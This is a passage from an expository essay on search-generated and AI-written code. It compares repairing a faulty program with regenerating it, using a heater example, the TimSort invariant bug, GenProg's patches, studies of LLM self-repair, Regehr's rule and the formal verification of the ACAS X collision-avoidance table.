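This is a strong argument for using proof to decide which programs to accept. It is less convincing for ranking every candidate, since a search also needs to know which failing programs are close to correct. Checking every candidate can also be slow. CryptOpt checks only the final program. Its checker takes about 0.3 seconds for one common encryption function, so checking all 200,000 changes in a search would take around 16 hours, or two years for the function that takes longest to check.

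Chlipala also warns that proving the wrong specification can be worse than having no proof, because it gives people a false sense of security, and he acknowledges that writing proper specifications is one of the main difficulties. The danger is greater if proof is the fitness function, because a search can exploit gaps in a specification just as it exploits flaws in a test. If the three steel safety properties were the whole fitness function, a controller that never rolled the slab would get a perfect score. An engineer writing a controller from the same three properties would also know that the mill is supposed to produce thinner steel.

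CryptOpt largely avoids this problem because mathematics defines what its programs must compute. There is no equally complete definition of a good landing or a well-run steel mill. Engineers can list properties that any acceptable controller must have, and each one rules out some bad programs, but they can't easily tell when the list is complete.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Proofs about programs have usually been expensive because experts had to write them. Kuepper and colleagues note that proving a whole compiler correct can be very labour-intensive, so they proved a checker correct instead. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, and the same skills are useful for proving programs correct. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

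AI may save the most work on searched code by finding invariants. It could first propose that the heater's power stays between 0 and 100, learn from a failed proof that 98 would be a problem, and then try restricting the power to multiples of 5. An engineer would work the same way, but the AI can try many more ideas. If the method works on large programs, it will matter less that a search leaves no record of its code's invariants. An AI could also find invariants for human-written code, including code whose authors have left.

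Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to choose what to prove. An AI could suggest that a steel controller should make progress on every pass, but an engineer would have to decide whether that was right, since there might be good reasons to wait. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what the engineer intended. The audit tool's proof was valid but useless because it compared a formula with itself. Kuepper and colleagues kept this check manageable by making CryptOpt's final theorem refer to little beyond the original mathematical program and the meaning of the processor's instructions. A comparable theorem for a lander would also have to describe the engines, the sensors and the wind, and the proof would hold for the real craft only if that description were accurate.

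## Why regenerating a program is not repairing it

Suppose the heater program that passed all 31 whole-degree tests goes into service, then runs the heater at full power when the room is at 21.5 degrees. The engineer could repair the program, which means finding the cause of the failure and removing it without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. Or the engineer could regenerate it by adding 21.5 degrees to the tests, running the search again and using whatever program comes out.

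Regeneration takes less thought, because nobody has to find out what went wrong. With 32 tests, the search might return this program:

```
power = 10 * (20 - T) + 1000 * ((2 * T) % 1)
if power > 100: power = 100
if power < 0: power = 0
```

It passes all 32 tests. The test temperatures are all whole numbers or 21.5, and doubling any of them gives a whole number, so the extra term is zero in every test. But at 21.25 degrees, 2 × T is 42.5, so the extra term adds 500 and the heater runs at full power in a room that is already too warm.

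The old program also failed at 21.25 degrees. Both programs are wrong at about 65% of temperatures between 0 and 30, so the second search removed the reported failure but almost no others. It also introduced new failures. At 25.04 degrees, the old program correctly leaves the heater off, while the new one runs it at about 30% power.

To repair the old program, the engineer would trace the high power to the second term, find that no requirement calls for it, and delete it. The program would then be correct at every temperature. The search could also have returned this corrected program, since it passes all 32 tests. But it would score higher than the other passing programs only if the fitness function rewarded short programs.

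A few new tests at random temperatures would almost certainly reveal the faults in the regenerated program before it went into service. The engineer would then have to choose again between repairing the program and running another search.

### What carries over to the new program

A reviewer can compare the repaired program with the original, see that one term is gone, and concentrate on what depended on it. If the program is regenerated instead, the engineer knows only that the old and new versions agree on the tests they both passed. Any code review, coverage measurement, proof or record of which line served which requirement applies to the old program, and so does the evidence from months of trouble-free operation.

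How much this matters depends on how hard it is to redo the checks. Running the steel controllers' automatic audit on a new controller takes almost no work. Redoing a proof that an expert guided by hand could take weeks.

Regeneration can also leave the cause of the failure undiscovered. Suppose a lander crashes because the simulator's gusts were weaker than real ones. If the engineer adds a test with the gust that caused the crash, the search may find a controller that survives it, but the simulator's other gusts are still too weak. Somebody looking for the cause might have noticed that the simulated gusts were too weak in general.

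Regeneration and repair overlap in practice. A search can start from the old program and penalise changes to it. If it returns the lander's 59 lines with one number altered, a reviewer can check the result much as they would check a repair. A repair to control code also seldom leaves the rest of the controller's behaviour unchanged, because its outputs affect its later inputs. Changing one braking threshold can alter the rest of a flight, so engineers have to rerun complete flights after a repair too.

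### The TimSort fault

A fault in TimSort shows how an author's invariant can guide a repair. Tim Peters designed this sorting routine for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it. TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them. It stores the lengths of the unmerged runs in a small array. The invariant, written in comments in the Java code, is that each run is longer than the next one and longer than the next two combined.

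The invariant determines how big the array has to be. If it holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the end of the array to the beginning that a few entries can cover a very long list. Java's array had 40 entries, and de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* that 39 would be enough for the longest list Java allows if the invariant held.

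However, the code didn't always maintain the invariant. After adding a run, it merged runs until the last three lengths satisfied the rule, and then stopped. De Gouw and colleagues give this example:

1. The lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and TimSort adds a run of 30.
2. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20. The lengths are now 120, 80, 45 and 30.
3. The last three satisfy the rule, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. TimSort stops merging.
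4. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false, and TimSort never checks that far back.

A list that causes this repeatedly can fill the array and crash the program. The first bug report, OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, contained the correct diagnosis and two possible fixes. Java's developers could make TimSort check one run further back, or they could enlarge the array. The report warned that it would be hard to prove how much space was enough.

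The developers enlarged the array. Riggs (2013), who worked on the change, found no explanation of how anyone had chosen the existing sizes. The new sizes stopped the reported crash, and the developers marked the bug as fixed.

De Gouw and colleagues then tried to prove the Java code correct. The proof needed the invariant, but while trying to establish it they found that it could fail. They used this failure to construct a list of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 entries, one more than Java's array had. They recommended restoring the invariant, because a larger array only "fixes the symptom".

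Python's developers took this advice. Peterson's *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to* adds one condition that makes TimSort check one run further back. Java's developers instead increased the 40 to 49. In the code review, OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015), one reviewer asked where the "magic number 49" had come from and how anybody knew it was big enough.

Forty-nine entries were not enough, because in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) constructed a list that needed 50. The figure of 49 relied on a claim by de Gouw and colleagues that the invariant could never fail at two neighbouring runs, but their proof contained a small error. Auger and colleagues calculated that Java's version would never need more than 86 entries without the invariant, but this took far more work than the calculation for Python's version. After a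 third bug report, which again urged the developers to restore the invariant, OpenJDK marked the fault as fixed in Java 11.0.1 and 12.

Enlarging the array, like adding 21.5 degrees to the heater's tests, dealt with the known failure but left its cause in place. People did this twice, even though they had the invariant in writing and an exact diagnosis, so having the author's reasoning available doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. But that reasoning did make a better repair possible. Someone investigating the same crash in an evolved sorting program would have found no comment saying how the lengths were supposed to grow, and might have thought a bigger array was the only option.

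The invariant also made the proof reusable. De Gouw and colleagues proved that TimSort with the invariant restored always finishes without an exception, though not that it sorts correctly. Android's developers had fixed the fault slightly differently, and the researchers could verify that version with only minor changes to their specification and proof.

Written invariants can be wrong. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich proved another of Java's sorting routines correct but found that an invariant stated in a source code comment was false. A maintainer who relied on that comment could have introduced a bug into a working program.

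### Patches found by search

In 2009, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the repair system GenProg. It starts from a faulty program that people wrote, a test the program fails and the tests it passes. It makes random changes, mostly in the parts of the program likely to contain the fault, and accepts a version that passes all the tests. Then it uses delta debugging to remove every change that isn't needed to pass them. This keeps most of the old program, much more than a new search would.

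GenProg's developers later reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined these patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Mistakes in the scripts that ran the tests had let most of the patches pass without giving the right outputs. The great majority of the patches amounted to deleting functionality, and some of these deletions created security holes. The researchers then built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

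Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, as it is for the heater. But a patch that removes a feature also removes any failure in that feature, and if the tests don't check the feature, GenProg can't distinguish the patch from a correct repair.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, also in 2015, tested GenProg and a similar tool on small programs written by students, then checked the patches with tests the tools had not seen. If a program already passed most of its original tests, a patch was as likely to break its behaviour on the new tests as to improve it. Patches were better when the original tests covered more of the program. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the original tests, and the tools did no worse than the students, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a patch is better simply because a person wrote it. Novices may understand their programs too poorly to do much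 more than change things until the tests pass.

### Correcting a program or asking for a new one

After an LLM's program fails a test, the LLM can receive the program and the error message and try to correct the program. Researchers call this self-repair. Alternatively, it can receive the original task again and write a new program without seeing the old one.

A fair comparison of repairing and regenerating programs must allow both methods the same number of attempts, because trying again helps even if the LLM learns nothing from the failure. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each of a set of difficult programming problems and tried once to correct each failure. Its success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 new programs. When it wrote only two programs and made ten attempts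 to correct each one, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 new programs.

Diagnosis seems to have been the main obstacle to repair. When human programmers explained what was wrong with GPT-4's programs, the share of its corrections that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. This is good evidence that repair depends on knowing the cause of the failure. It also shows that people can often find that cause in a program they didn't write, at least if the program is short and they know what it should do.

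In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the effect of showing an LLM its failed program from the effect of telling it why the program failed. Small LLMs attempted 378 Python tasks, with up to eight retries, using a version of the task set that had many more tests than the original. The smallest of the main models, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh each time. It solved 68.8% when it was shown its failed program and told only that it was wrong, and the same percentage when it was also given the failing input and the correct answer.

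Verma attributes this to anchoring. LLMs that saw their failed programs returned almost the same program in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% for those that started afresh. The penalty for self-repair was smaller for more capable models, presumably because their first attempts were closer to being right, and it was not statistically significant for the model with 7 billion parameters. Self-repair appeared to help the smallest model by 12.2 percentage points when compared with making no retries.

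Stronger models do better at self-repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared self-repair with generating new programs on 164 Python problems, allowing five attempts for each method. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, solved 93.3% with self-repair and 90.9% with new programs, and self-repair needed less than half as much text. A model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better with new programs. The new programs were sampled with more randomness than the corrections, so these differences may not be due to the method alone. In the steel-rolling searches too, refining a controller usually gave a better result than the first draft.

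The LLMs' success also depended on the kind of fault. Arimbur found that they eventually corrected about 77% of programs that used an undefined name but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. An error message identifies the undefined name, but it is hard to tell from a wrong answer what caused it. Most faults in controllers are of the second kind, as when the lander fires the wrong engine and no error message appears.

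All three studies count a program as successful if it passes the tests that exposed the fault, so they don't measure overfitting. They also use programs that had never worked, for which anchoring is purely a disadvantage. When a controller has run well for a year and failed once, a repair should stay close to the old program, as an anchored LLM does. The studies also used models that are small or well over a year old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents, which can run experiments on a program before they change it.

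### Regehr's rule

Soon after GenProg appeared, John Regehr, whose research group finds bugs in compilers, proposed that software may evolve if people can treat it as a black box and verify its results from outside, but that program logic developers have to understand, analyse and maintain should not. He had first considered allowing only non-critical software to evolve, but decided that this was the wrong distinction.

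One of his examples is control code, such as the valve timings for a car engine. A search could choose these because engineers can measure how the engine performs and don't care where the numbers came from. A search could also choose the rule an operating system uses to guess which data a program will need next, since a bad guess slows the computer but breaks nothing. A compiler bug is different because the fix has to fit the logic around it.

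Regehr invited researchers in evolutionary repair to prove him wrong. He would send his compiler bug reports to them and to the maintainers of LLVM and GCC at the same time. If the researchers got five evolved patches accepted, he would apologise publicly and buy them beer.

One reader objected that the rule was too vague. Anyone can check whether LLVM's maintainers would accept a patch by sending it to them, the reader argued, so the rule would seem to allow evolving compiler patches. The reader added that a program could come with a proof of its correctness, and suspected that the only real problem with evolution was that it took too long. Regehr replied that software maintenance needs good taste anyway, so he didn't mind that applying the rule needed some too. He agreed that evolving patches would be fine for a program that people could test exhaustively, but doubted that this would help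 much in practice.

Another reader suggested using an evolved patch as a clue. A programmer could find which change makes the failure disappear, work out why, and then write a proper fix. This would work well for the heater, because the old and regenerated programs differ only in their second term, and the engineer would find the fault directly by comparing them.

LLVM has since accepted some code that came from a search. AlphaDev's sorting routines almost fully meet Regehr's condition, because people can test them exhaustively. LLVM's policy on LLM-written patches is also close to his rule, since it keeps people who understand the compiler's logic in charge of it. But neither amounts to the fully automatic repair of compiler bugs that Regehr had in mind.

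### The case for regeneration

Whenever programmers change a line of source code, a compiler regenerates the machine code. The new version may look quite different from the old one, but nothing is lost because everything worth preserving is in the source.

Search-generated code can work the same way if its specification is complete and a computer can check the code against it. When a new processor comes out, an engineer can run CryptOpt again to generate a new encryption routine, and discard the old one once CryptOpt's checker proves the new one correct, however different the two look.

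Winstein and Balakrishnan make a similar argument for Remy, whose rules for sending data have no such proof. They point out that it is hard to say why one hand-designed version of TCP is better than another. When two of Remy's rule sets differ, they argue, it is always because the two make different assumptions about the network, they pursue different goals, or one is better optimised. An engineer who learns that a network has 100 senders instead of the assumed two can correct that assumption and have new rules within hours. This removes an identified cause of failure, but the engineer makes the correction in the input to the search, not in the rules themselves.

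The third reason, "better optimised", is the weak point because it includes luck. Remy tests its rules on randomly drawn networks, so two runs with the same assumptions and goal could produce different rules. If the new rules behave worse on a network outside the design range, neither the assumptions nor the goal explains it. Correcting an assumption can also change behaviour elsewhere. For example, rules designed for up to 100 senders waste capacity when there are only one or two.

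Insisting on code that people can repair also has a drawback. Winstein and Balakrishnan tried to write better rules than Remy's by hand and failed.

### How engineers revise ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of this argument, because people wrote the older system, TCAS, by hand and computed its successor from a model. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. By 2012, all large passenger and cargo aircraft had to carry it.

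TCAS is a large collection of hand-written rules, and decades of human maintenance have not kept them understandable. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), it contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a specialist as saying that only a few people really understand the logic, and that improvements depend on them. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe the logic as difficult to modify.

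In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed TCAS, while the other followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted it. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the first crew, but its rules did not allow this. Engineers later changed the rules to handle that situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that making TCAS robust in general would require a fundamental redesign.

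The redesign is called ACAS X. Its developers wrote a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the chance that a pilot doesn't do as instructed, and put a cost on each undesirable event. A near-collision costs a lot and an alert costs a little. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards:

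cost(s) = minₐ [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × cost(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible instruction, c(a) is the penalty for giving it, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum covers every situation that could come next. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 for an alert. If a near-collision follows 10% of the time without an alert and 2% of the time after "climb", the average penalty is 100 for staying silent and 1 + 20 = 21 for "climb", so the computer writes "climb" in the table.

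To revise ACAS X, its developers change the model or the costs, compute a new table and upload it to the aircraft, without changing the program that looks up the entries. Computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012.

Most of the luck in Winstein and Balakrishnan's third reason is absent here, because dynamic programming isn't a random search and the same model and costs always give the same table. If the developers raised the cost of an alert in the example from 1 to 90, "climb" would cost 110 and the entry would change to silence, and anybody could trace the change to the higher alert cost. An engineer can often explain an odd entry in the same way. In a simplified version of the table, the best choice less than five seconds before a possible collision is to give no advice, presumably because pilots take about five seconds to respond.

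### What the formal checks found

The model could still be wrong, and a new table can change the advice in any of millions of situations. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore checked the table itself, as they describe in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The table has two parts, with about 700,000 and 38 million entries, so nobody could review it by hand. The researchers defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and worked in three steps:

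1. For each instruction, they used the physics of flight to work out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the instruction avoids a near-collision.
2. They proved with a theorem prover that the safe regions are correct.
3. They had a computer compare the advice at the table's grid points with the safe regions.

Suppose an aircraft flying level receives a single instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the researchers' model, the pilot may take five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. If the aircraft stays level until the pilot reacts, it needs about 10.5 seconds to gain 100 feet. The instruction comes too late to gain that height if another aircraft at the same level will arrive in eight seconds.

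The comparison showed that parts of the table were provably safe. The researchers also found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near-collision, and reported them to the ACAS X developers. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* describes conflicts they had already found in an earlier version of the system.

The first two steps don't depend on the table, so when the developers compute a new one, the proofs still hold and only the comparison has to be repeated. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the safe regions are easy to adapt to new versions because they contain symbols instead of particular numbers. In effect, people need to understand the model, the costs and the safe regions rather than the program. This may well make ACAS X easier to revise than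 TCAS, even though nobody wrote its table by hand.

In their check, Jeannin and colleagues assume the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and they leave out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. They also reject any instruction that isn't safe indefinitely, even though ACAS X might correct it a few seconds later, so a rejected instruction wouldn't always bring the aircraft too close together. The 2021 work drops the straight-flight assumption and lets the other pilot make independent decisions.

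People can improve the safe regions without losing the earlier proofs. Jeannin and colleagues wrote each region in two forms, one easy to reason about and one that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proved them equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these two forms as a test case for a general method of changing a model while carrying over its proof.

The safe regions don't cover everything the developers want from a table. Pilots would soon ignore a system that told them to climb or descend whenever another aircraft appeared, even if every instruction was safe. Each time the developers compute a new table, they have to simulate ordinary traffic to find out whether it alerts too often.
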